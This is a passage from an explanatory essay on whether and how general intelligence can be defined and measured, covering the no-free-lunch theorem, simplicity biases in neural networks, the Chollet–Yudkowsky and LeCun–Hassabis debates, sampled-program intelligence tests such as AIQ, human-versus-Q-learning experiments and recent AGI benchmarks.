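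People chose to collect all these data, usually because they expected to find a pattern. Nobody publishes a benchmark for predicting fair lottery draws, for example, because there is no pattern to find. The data therefore show that the problems people work on have structure in common and are far from the uniform average, but they are weaker evidence about problems that people have ignored.

### How a preference for simplicity helps

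A common structure helps a learner only if the learner is biased toward it. Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and this bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained networks with random settings produced repetitive sequences such as 0000000000 far more often than coin flips would.

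Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether this preference is what makes networks learn. To keep the case small enough to analyse completely, they used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They trained a network on 64 of the combinations until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. The network could represent all of these functions, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ of them fit any given set of 64 examples.

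In one experiment, increasing the spread of a neural network's random starting values weakened its preference for simple functions without changing its size. The network predicted simple functions well with the strong preference and significantly worse with the weaker one. It did poorly on very complex functions in both cases. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the examples did no better than chance. All three learners perform equally badly when averaged over every target function, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

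The preference for simple functions has to be strong because each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of available functions. To keep complex functions from outweighing simple ones in total probability, a learner needs to halve each function's probability with every extra bit. The better network's probabilities fell at almost exactly this rate. The other network still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of complex functions.

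The halving resembles the weighting in Υ, but it does not by itself justify Legg and Hutter's choice. The researchers measured complexity with an ordinary compression method, and their experiment shows only that a strong simplicity preference helps with simple targets. It does not show that real targets are simple, and a simple answer may be wrong even when it fits the available data. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that simple solutions to hard problems often rely on superficial features. For example, a network might distinguish cows from camels by looking for grass or sand, and then fail with a cow on a beach. The shortcut works wherever the backgrounds stay the same, so its success also depends on the distribution.

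### Chollet and Yudkowsky

The AI researcher François Chollet brought the no-free-lunch theorem into a public dispute in 2017. His essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* argued against the prediction that a self-improving AI would quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet states that intelligence is situational and that "there is no such thing as general intelligence".

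One was the no-free-lunch theorem, which he took to show that no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. The theorem shows this only when all problems are weighted equally, and the compression results rule out equal weighting for the problems people study.

A better reason to doubt that humans are general is that their brains have built-in assumptions. Mind Matters (2018) quotes Chollet's examples, including hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck and eyes in a moving head. He thinks people need these preconceptions before they can learn to control their bodies. This is plausible, but every successful learner needs some preference among the explanations that fit its data. Mingard and colleagues' better network had a very strong preference and could still represent every function. Built-in assumptions therefore show that people do not start from nothing, but they do not show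 how narrow a range of things people can learn.

Chollet's main argument was that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, surroundings, other people and culture. He thought that most human intelligence lies in civilisation, and that people's environment currently limits them more than their brains do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded in the institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee, and that the civilisation of 2017 could seem magical to someone from 1517.

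Human brains changed little between 1517 and 2017, so the gains of those five centuries must have come mainly from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions, which supports Chollet. But chimpanzees raised in human homes, surrounded by human culture, have not learned language as children do. A culture can greatly increase what an individual achieves, but only if the individual's brain can absorb it. Even if people's environment is now their main limit, an agent with a different brain might get more out of the same environment.

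A universal measure averages over situations, so it is also compatible with Chollet's claim that performance depends on the situation. The disagreement is about whether the average is informative, which depends on how strongly success in one environment correlates with success in others.

### LeCun and Hassabis

A similar dispute began in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, called general intelligence a meaningless concept on a podcast. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, although humans are specialised. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports his examples: computers easily beat people at chess, calculators are faster and more accurate at arithmetic, and other animals do some tasks better. LeCun said we seem general to ourselves only because we are "general in all of the problems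 that we can imagine".

The fact that computers beat people at chess doesn't show that humans are specialised. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun attributes these losses to people lacking the memory and speed to search through enough possible moves. That is a good explanation, but an agent can be general without being the best at anything, just as a decathlete can lose every event to a specialist. To show that people are specialised, one would have to show that their abilities cover few kinds of problem, and losing at one kind is weak evidence of that.

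The point about imagination is stronger. If people write the list of problems on which they judge themselves, they will tend to leave out problems they can't conceive of. People invented chess, for example, and kept it because they enjoyed playing it. A bat's list might give much more weight to navigating by echoes.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the distribution it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunter-gathering, had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

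The argument from Turing machines is too broad because it would count almost every computer as generally intelligent. Given enough memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program, including a modern AI model, though very slowly.

Running a program also differs from finding it, as in the earlier example of the 1,024 buttons. Anyone who knows a lock's 40-bit code can open it, but finding the code by trying one possibility per second would take about 17,000 years on average. More intelligence wouldn't help unless it revealed something about the code, such as a clue to how the owner chose it.

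Mingard and colleagues' experiment shows the same difference with limited data instead of limited time. Both of their networks could represent every function of seven inputs, so their theoretical range can't explain why the one with the stronger bias toward simple functions learned those functions much better from 64 examples. An agent's score depends on how well it does with the data and time it has.

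There is also some doubt about calling AI models approximate Turing machines. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer, the design behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation per input and can consider only a finite amount of text, so it cannot run many simple programs that need more steps unless it gets more computation and memory. Hassabis's condition of enough time and memory answers this objection in theory, but learners in practice have limited amounts of both.

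His historical argument is better evidence because it concerns what people have learned. No ancestor survived by designing aircraft, so evolution can't have selected for that skill directly. LeCun could object that people choose problems suited to their minds, which may explain chess. It explains aircraft less well, because aerodynamics doesn't adapt to human abilities and a badly designed plane crashes. Still, people chose to work on flight, and we hear less about problems on which they made no progress. Aircraft also took thousands of engineers and generations of earlier scientists to develop, as Chollet would point out. They show that human societies can learn far beyond the conditions in which their members evolved, but not how much of this ability one brain has.

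### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors answered Hassabis in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and Hassabis's general intelligence to mean being able to adapt to any computable task. They argue that humans can do neither, because even if brains are approximately universal computers, finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

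The fraction is tiny for every possible agent, not only for humans. Of the 3 × 10³⁸ functions of seven inputs, the vast majority have no description much shorter than a full table of their 128 outputs. No agent can predict the missing entries of such a table, so these functions can't show that humans are more specialised than any other agent. It would be more useful to compare what humans can learn with what some other agent could learn with similar data and time. Humans may well have large gaps by that measure. Goldfeder and colleagues mention high-dimensional statistics, which people handle badly and machines can handle well.

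Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument also relies on no free lunch. They argue that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. This assumes that the tasks have little in common. A person who learns to read can use that skill in law, cooking and chemistry without spending energy to learn it again for each. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete. The evidence from Goldblum and colleagues suggests that shared structure is common, at least among the problems people collect data on.

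Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could have strong ability in every computable environment. But Υ is a scale, so an agent can have a score without reaching the top, and those scores can still be useful for comparing agents.

They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence in place of artificial general intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills, which fits their view that no list of fixed tests will ever be complete. A system that starts out ignorant but learns fast would score well on this measure.

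Comparing systems by how fast they learn still requires weighting the tasks, since one system may learn card games faster and another may learn languages faster. The proposal includes tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", a term that Goldfeder and colleagues do not define, though they mention economic value and social agreement as candidates. Whoever defines it will largely determine the environment distribution.

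It's also odd to call such a system specialised, since a system that could learn to outdo people at everything they do would be general by most ordinary uses of the word. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to one by Chollet, and that they object to describing it as general. The remaining disagreement is about how to build such a system. They expect an AI that folds both proteins and laundry to lose to a specialist at each task. LeCun made the same point about science in an interview published in 2026, saying that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, though he mentioned a hope for more generic ones.

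Even if specialists perform best, someone could combine them into one agent. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could choose among 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 examples. With a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error rate on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on those examples. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system could match specialists by sending each task to a suitable part of itself. A universal measure would score the whole collection as a single agent, possibly a very general one.

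### Whether generality is undefined without a task distribution

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. To qualify, an agent must meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer of learning to new tasks, and robustness. Majumdar concludes that a claim of general intelligence without these details is undefined rather than false.

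A simple proof that generality is relative uses one task at which the agent does well and another at which it does badly. The agent scores high under a distribution that puts all its weight on the first task and low under one that puts all its weight on the second. This is correct about scores and holds for almost any agent. But the proof compares only two extreme distributions, so it doesn't show that the score would differ much between distributions that people might reasonably choose.

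Some claims can also be made without choosing a distribution. Majumdar proves that an agent's lowest average over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. If that score is 0.8, the agent's average is above 0.7 whichever distribution is used. Majumdar regards such worst-case standards as unsuitable for large families of tasks, because a single impossible task makes every agent fail. This is a good practical objection, but it makes the standard hard to meet, not meaningless.

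The paper claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy an agent's general intelligence. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction δ of the weight moves from some tasks to others. The average score changes by at most δ, because no two scores differ by more than 1. Moving 1% of the weight can therefore lower an average of 0.705 to 0.695 at worst. If the pass mark is 0.70, the agent goes from passing to failing, although its score has fallen by only 0.01.

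The same limit applies to the earlier example with two toy machines. Swapping two programs moved a quarter of the weight, and agent 1's score fell from 0.60 to 0.40, within the limit of 0.25. Each agent's score can change by up to δ, so a lead of more than 2δ cannot be reversed. Leike and Hutter could produce much larger reversals because their machines moved nearly all of the weight.

Majumdar's condition of breadth works like a pass mark, such as success on tasks that make up at least 95% of the weight. Under the theorem, a shift of more than 5% can then make the agent fail, so the shift has to exceed the tolerated failure rate and is not arbitrarily small. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks by weight would still pass after any shift of 4%. Only an agent right at the limit could fail after a tiny shift, and this is true of any pass mark.

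Two of the other results have similar problems. One states that an agent isn't robust if some disturbance harms its performance on any tasks with positive weight. The proof works only if the definition of robustness tolerates no failures. If it tolerates failures on 5% of tasks, an agent still counts as robust when a disturbance harms its performance on 1%. The other result limits the expected gap between an agent's average score on tasks it has practised and its average on new ones. The gap is small if the agent has stored little information about the particular tasks it practised. A small gap means that practice scores are a good guide to performance on new tasks, but Majumdar infers that in this case they can't reliably show how well learning transfers.

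Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is generally intelligent. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever. If the definition's budget forces every agent to stop in time and the family of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run the agent on all of them, though this would take far too long for large families. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for all agents, so someone might still be able to establish the answer for a particular one.

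Majumdar also concludes that predictions of when AI will reach general intelligence are "category errors" unless they name a distribution. The limit on small shifts suggests a milder view. If the distributions people have in mind differ by only a few percent of the weight, an AI's average score is nearly the same under all of them, and the prediction is clear enough to check. But if they differ by half the weight, two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

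## Tests that sample environments from random programs

Υ cannot be computed, but a tester can estimate a similar average by sampling. The tester draws a program at random, runs it as an environment, lets the agent interact with it for a fixed time and records the rewards. The agent's score is its average reward over many such programs.

Picking each bit of a program at random also weights the environments, because short programs turn up more often than long ones, so the tester doesn't have to calculate K. The weights differ slightly from those in Υ, because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not just the shortest one.

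### The algorithmic intelligence quotient

Legg and the computer scientist Joel Veness built such a test in 2011 and described it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They called its score the algorithmic intelligence quotient, or AIQ.

Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight commands, such as moving along a tape, adding one to a cell or repeating a loop. They chose BF because random programs are easy to generate in it. They also added a command that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's latest actions from one tape and writes two symbols on another. The first is the reward, scaled between −100 and 100, and the second is the observation.

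To make the test practical, Legg and Veness also discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, including those that would never have finished. About 90% of programs stayed within this limit. They replaced the cap on total reward with an average reward over a fixed number of cycles, because nobody can tell whether a random program respects the cap. A sign bit at the start of each program, like the one Alexander and Hutter later used, gives an agent that acts at random a score of zero.

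The test compared six agents. Random chooses its actions at random. Freq usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations. Three agents used versions of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table estimating how much reward, immediate and later, each action will lead to in each situation. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also gives earlier actions some credit for a reward, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. The sixth agent was MC-AIXI, the practical descendant of AIXI. Each agent faced 10,000 sampled programs except MC-AIXI, which was too slow for that many.

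With 100,000 cycles per program, the agents ranked from lowest to highest score were Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. With fewer cycles, the learning agents scored lower. Their order stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, which lost its lead because its more detailed model takes longer to learn. The length of the trials can therefore change the ranking, as the discount factor did in the earlier comparison between a quick agent and an explorer.

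Legg and Veness then modified the machine to use 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of the standard five. The results were qualitatively the same, although all agents took longer to learn when there were more possible actions and observations. Using longer observations or swapping the order of observation and reward also made no qualitative difference, and raising the computing limit had no measurable effect.

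The sampled programs also give some evidence on whether simple environments dominate a universal prior. Almost 40% had ten commands or fewer, and those with fewer than five produced nothing very interesting. But a significant share had 20 commands or more, and Legg and Veness could not understand many of the environments with about 30.

### What one family of machines can show

Leike and Hutter proved that universal intelligence measures rank agents absurdly when defined with certain universal machines. Legg and Veness's AIQ test, which used a fairly simple machine, ranked a few familiar agents sensibly. It was the first machine they tried, which is some evidence that machines giving sensible rankings are not rare.

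However, versions of BF with different numbers of symbols are closely related, and short programs tend to do similar things on all of them. Legg and Veness expected a machine like the programming language Lisp to give more weight to environments built from lists, and one like Prolog to give more weight to environments with logical rules, but they tested neither. In addition, half of their agents were versions of a single algorithm. An improved version of an algorithm is likely to beat the original in most environments, so it should stay ahead under many different weightings. Agents with different strengths would provide a harder test.

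Later work found the ranking less stable than the original results suggested. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. On the five-symbol machine, the agents finished in the same order, and the scores of Freq and the three Q-learners were within 1.4 points of the originals. MC-AIXI's scores differed by up to 4.3 points, but its original settings were unknown.

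This time, changing the number of symbols affected the results. As the number of possible actions grew, every learning agent's score fell except Freq's, and the order of the agents changed. MC-AIXI's score fell the most. Vadinský suggested that the agents' settings might have been too finely tuned to the five-symbol machine. If so, settings that suited one environment distribution gave the agents less of an advantage under another, even though the two machines differed only in their number of symbols.

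Scores on a single machine also varied widely with an agent's settings. Across 840 configurations of MC-AIXI, the average score ranged from about 27 points for the weakest group to 52 for the strongest. A ranking of agents therefore partly reflects how well they were tuned. In the published replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings and dependent on the reference machine. The differences between agents were very small, possibly because the environments were not complex enough.

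A later comparison fits that suspicion. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two agents based on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to handle environments too complicated to represent in a table. Given enough training time, the agents' best scores were comparable to those of ordinary Q-learning, and large differences appeared only when training was short. The ability to handle complicated environments apparently adds little to an agent's score on this test.

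### A test that adapts to the examinee

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test for any examinee, whether human, animal or machine, slow or fast, inept or brilliant. They also wanted it to be an "anytime" test, meaning that the tester could stop at any moment and still get a score. The score would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

One argument against drawing environments directly from a universal prior is that it wastes most of the testing time. By a rough estimate, the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the weight. This figure depends on the machine, and the BF samples contained far more long programs than the estimate implies. Many environments are also useless for comparing agents because they always give the same reward or stop responding.

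Legg and Hutter had already noted that a complex environment can be easy. One reason is that an agent may never reach the difficult part. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices between left and right, and only one sequence leads to the difficult part. An agent that chooses at random has about a one in a million chance of getting there, so it will almost certainly find the environment simple.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed two conditions for environments. An environment must be reward-sensitive, meaning that at every point the agent can still affect its rewards within a set number of actions. It must also be balanced, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random averages zero. They also added the logarithm of an environment's longest response time to its program length, so that slow environments count as more complex. This version of complexity is computable if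 the number of cycles is limited.

Reward sensitivity excludes the heaven and hell in Leike and Hutter's proofs, where nothing the agent does after its first action makes any difference, but it doesn't exclude close copies. For example, going left could lead to rewards of either 0.98 or 1 forever, and going right to rewards of either −0.98 or −1, depending on the agent's later actions. The agent can always affect its rewards, and a random agent averages zero. A contrived machine could therefore still give this environment nearly all the weight, so that an agent's score would depend almost entirely on its first action.

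The two conditions also leave open how much weight simple environments should get relative to complex ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe illustrate this with four imaginary agents. One of them ranks second if simple environments dominate the average, but last if only the most complex environments count, scoring 0.15 while the others each score 0.20.

Their solution is to adapt the complexity of the environments to the examinee's performance. This saves time, because examinees don't spend it on environments that are trivial or hopeless for them. But different agents may then take different tests, and comparing their results requires a rule for how much success in a hard environment counts relative to success in an easy one. Such a rule works much like a set of weights.

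### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and Q-learning a simplified version of this test. This version didn't adapt to the examinee, and its environments did not come from a universal machine. The human participants were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

Each environment was a set of coloured squares with a choice of moves between them. Two symbols, which the researchers called Good and Evil, moved around in a repeating pattern. Good left positive rewards in the squares it visited, and Evil left negative ones. Participants could see all the squares but had to work out which symbol was which. To score well, they had to learn where Good would go next and collect its rewards.

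The test had seven environments with three to nine squares. The smallest lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and all seven together took 350 steps, or roughly 20 minutes. Each participant and a fresh copy of Q-learning completed the same seven environments, making 140 exercises for the participants and 140 for Q-learning.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the humans 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150), on a scale where acting at random gives zero. An analysis of variance found no significant difference between Q-learning and the humans (F = 0.461, p = 0.506) and no effect of the number of squares. Both did worse when the movement pattern was harder to compress, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for the humans.

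A non-significant difference among 20 participants doesn't prove that people and Q-learning performed equally well. A rough calculation from the reported figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from 0.09 in favour of Q-learning to 0.05 in favour of people. The experiment is therefore compatible with a small human advantage on this test, but not a large one.

### Why people did no better

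Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their test was not general enough and had failed to place Q-learning and people on a common scale, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They compared this to an earlier finding that fairly simple programs can do well on IQ tests. A test that is useful for comparisons among people or among programs may still give misleading results when it compares people with programs.

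They thought the main problem might be the environment distribution. They argued that a universal prior favours very simple patterns and makes rich interaction practically impossible, even in environments with a high K. They wanted to give more weight to environments where agents build on earlier knowledge, interact with other agents and face surroundings that react to them.

The experiment supports this diagnosis only indirectly, because the researchers didn't use a universal prior to generate the patterns. They strung together a random number of random moves, and the average number of moves equalled the number of squares. Legg and Veness suspected that this random structure suited algorithms better than people. A sequence such as 2, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 0, 0 has no obvious rule to discover, so an examinee can only memorise it, and people's ability to find rules is of little use.

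The interface may also have held people back. The designers used neutral symbols so that participants wouldn't have an unfair advantage. A skull and crossbones, for example, would have immediately identified Evil to anyone who knew what it meant. Neutral symbols make the test fairer to Q-learning, but they also prevent people from using outside knowledge, which they rely on in nearly everything they do.

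Q-learning had some help from earlier experience, while the participants began with only the instructions. The researchers chose its two main settings by trying each of 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions of 10,000 steps, for a total of 4 billion steps in similar environments. Each copy still started the test with an empty table, but its settings were well suited to the test.

The trials were short, and participants found some of the more complex patterns very difficult. Longer trials might have helped participants work these out. But Q-learning also needs many steps to learn, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought extra time might increase its lead.

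These explanations all assume that people are more intelligent than Q-learning and that a good test would show it. Rejecting a test because it misses a clear difference can be reasonable, as it would be for a thermometer that gives the same reading for ice and boiling water. But if researchers choose an environment distribution because it ranks people above a simple algorithm, the resulting score is not independent evidence that people are more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's view allows for learning algorithms that outscore people, so the result being explained could be a correct measurement of how people perform in a class of environments unlike their own.

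### Environments that contain other agents

In *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (2011), Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues proposed a different distribution. They argued that, for most reference machines, a random environment has almost no chance of containing another agent. They likened the use of a universal prior to evaluating intelligent agents for life on Mars. On Earth, intelligence evolved among other living things that compete, cooperate and try to predict one another. They also cited a study in which chimpanzees and human children performed similarly on problems about space, quantity and causes, but the children did better on social problems.

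The Darwin–Wallace distribution, named after the two discoverers of natural selection, starts with a random environment and a group of random agents, all drawn with a preference for short programs. The agents act together and collect rewards. At every step each agent may die, with a probability that depends on its average reward R, for example δ(1 − R)/2. New agents replace the dead ones.

If δ is 0.1, an agent with an average reward of 0.8 has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one with an average of −0.8 has a 9% chance. The first has about a 61% chance of surviving 50 steps, and the second has less than a 1% chance. Successful agents therefore become more common, and the survivors face increasingly capable agents.

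The environment may also change at any step while the agents remain, which favours agents that can adapt over those that suit only one environment. All agents have the same body, so differences in success come from behaviour. Unlike natural evolution, the process has no reproduction or mutation.

The proposal makes other agents a normal part of the test, but the weights still depend on the choice of one reference machine for the environments and another for the agents, as well as on the number of agents, the risk of death, how fast environments change and the number of steps. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that these choices give infinitely many definitions of intelligence. They add that an ordinary universal prior could approximately match their distribution if someone found the right reference machine. They justify their weights with a claim about the conditions in which intelligence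 evolved.

The distribution is uncomputable, so one proposal is to approximate it with a series of tests. Agents that do well in one test become the other agents in the environments of the next. A population built this way could eventually be a harder environment to do well in than human society.

### The effect of company

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, took a first step by putting several agents in the same environment. They used 100 environments, again with nine squares and with Good and Evil. Three agents used the learning algorithms Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning, which are closely related. The others were a random agent, an agent that followed Good whenever it was in an adjacent square, and an "oracle" that could foresee Good's next move.

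When tested alone, the follower averaged slightly more than 0.5, and the three learners approached its score after 10,000 steps. When all six agents shared an environment and competed for the same rewards, the learners did no better than the random agent. The follower still collected a fair share of the rewards, so the learners' poor results were not simply due to the oracle taking everything.

Removing the oracle and the follower didn't help the learners much, and they still failed to reach 0.02 within 10,000 steps. When the random agent was also removed, Q-learning and SARSA got close to 0.2, but only after about 100,000 steps.

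The learners failed because their tables have a separate entry for each arrangement of the squares' contents. Each added agent can be in any of nine squares, so it multiplies the number of arrangements by up to nine, and five added agents multiply it by up to 59,049. The learners rarely saw the same arrangement often enough to learn from it.

Cooperation was also difficult because, when all agents received the average of the group's rewards, each learner had trouble telling whether its own action had helped. With two teams of two, one member of a team typically averaged about 0.13 and the other close to zero.

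These experiments show that adding other agents can ruin an algorithm's performance, but not that the algorithm lacked social intelligence. Even an agent that moved at random, and so had no intentions to understand, made it perform worse. A learner that treated similar arrangements alike might have coped much better, and Insa-Cabrera and colleagues noted that they hadn't tried one. They guessed that people would manage in these environments and that the real difference between people and Q-learning would then appear. No people took part, however, so the experiments don't show whether adding other agents would have changed the 2011 result.

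### Networks trained on random programs and invented worlds

Most of the agents described so far learn each environment from scratch. A neural network can instead be trained on a huge number of generated examples before the test. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to predict the output of random programs on a universal machine. Larger networks performed better, and some of what they had learned carried over to other kinds of sequences.

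Such training pushes a network towards Solomonoff's predictor for the machine that produced the data. Legg and Veness remarked in 2011 that AIXI would score highly on any reference machine if it could first train on samples from that machine. This training can reduce the effect of a poor prior on the agent, but somebody still has to choose the reference machine that supplies the samples.

Random programs make it hard to tell how new a test problem is, because two different programs may produce similar patterns. *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* (Gangloff and Hůla, 2026) avoids this problem by using small worlds with explicit rules. Each world is a type of puzzle on a six-by-six grid. As in Sudoku, every row and column must contain each number from 1 to 6 once. Worlds differ in their two to four further rules, taken from a pool of 49. For example, a rule may require each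 number in the sixth row to be three more than the number in the same column of the first row, wrapping around from 6 to 1.

Small neural networks, each with just over a million adjustable parameters, trained on 2,000 puzzles from each of 500 worlds. One network had to infer what it could about the rules from the unfinished puzzle alone. Another also received a symbolic description of the rules, and a third received two solved puzzles from the same world. The following table gives the share of new puzzles in which each network filled in every square correctly.

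| What was new in the test | No rule information | Description of the rules | Two solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| The combination of rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Pairs of rules never seen together | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| A rule, after training on closely related rules | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| A rule, without such training | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

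The network handled new combinations of rules easily as long as it had trained on similar pairings. For the third row of the table, Gangloff and Hůla divided the rules into two groups and never combined rules from different groups during training. Both informed networks then did much worse on worlds that combined the groups, although each had trained on every individual rule.

In the last two rows, the new rules linked the numbers in pairs of columns. When the networks had not practiced on other links between columns, the one given a correct description did worse than the one given no information. Gangloff and Hůla think it relied on descriptions and had never learned to infer rules from the puzzle itself. Hiding the description in half of the training examples raised its score from 34.6% to 58.8%, which supports their explanation.

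The network's design and the test worlds stayed the same while its training changed, so the training caused the difference. When Gangloff and Hůla gradually added training worlds that mixed the two groups of rules, the network with descriptions started 15 percentage points behind the one with examples, but overtook it once about a fifth of the training worlds were mixed. A tester who saw only one of these networks could easily misjudge how general its design was.

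Gangloff and Hůla tested only one small type of network and no large language models, which may approach such puzzles very differently. They consider their worlds less centred on humans than ARC, a well-known set of visual puzzles for AI, because the rules don't depend on how humans see shapes and colours. But they chose many of the rules because they resemble popular variants of Sudoku, so human taste still influenced the environment class.

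## Benchmark scores under different choices of tasks

Most comparisons of current AI systems rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The overall score is usually an average over the tasks, so a benchmark is an environment distribution that its designers chose directly instead of deriving it from program lengths. Every task outside the set has zero weight. Recent benchmarks differ widely in what their tasks are meant to represent.

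### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as its standard, much as Legg suggested taking human intelligence as the reference point. It draws its list of mental abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. Ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, are worth 10 points each, and an AI with all 100 points would qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

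OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights let strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. A system with 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage would still get nine points for the two abilities together, although it could not retain anything it learned.

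Doubling the weight of memory storage, and shrinking the other weights to keep the total the same, lowers GPT-5's score from 57 to 51 and GPT-4's from 27 to 24. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead changes the kind of average, using an exponent that sets how heavily weak abilities count. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average, while 0.5 lowers GPT-5 to 49 and GPT-4 to 15. At 0 or below, both models score zero, because a zero on any one ability makes the whole average zero.

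None of these changes puts GPT-4 ahead, because it ties with GPT-5 on three abilities and scores lower on the other seven. GPT-5 therefore dominates GPT-4 in the sense used earlier for agents, and the weights affect only how close GPT-5's score is to 100.

### Paid work

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that they measure human-level AI rather than the ability to do specialised jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures that ability with 240 projects, most of which were bought from freelancers who had already completed them. The projects include animation, architecture and data analysis, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

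The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The projects come from the market, but Mazeika and colleagues shaped the distribution by choosing which kinds to include. The freelance platform Upwork divides its work into 64 categories, and the final set covers 23 of them. The researchers left out projects that require interaction with people, so negotiating with a client, for example, has no weight. They also left out physical work and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results.

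The index also weights its projects in more than one way. The headline figure gives all 240 projects equal weight, while another weights them by price. A $10,000 project makes up about 0.4% of the total under equal weighting and about 7% under price weighting. An agent that could do only cheap projects would score much higher under equal weighting.

### Puzzles that are new to the test-taker

Chollet, who had argued in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, proposed his own measure in 2019. Oldenburg and colleagues describe it as a measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than how well it performs particular tasks. If two agents play a game equally well, the one that needed less practice and less built-in knowledge counts as more intelligent. Υ does not adjust for what an agent knew at the start. But Chollet's measure still requires choosing a set of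 tasks, as does the measure of learning speed that Goldfeder and colleagues proposed.

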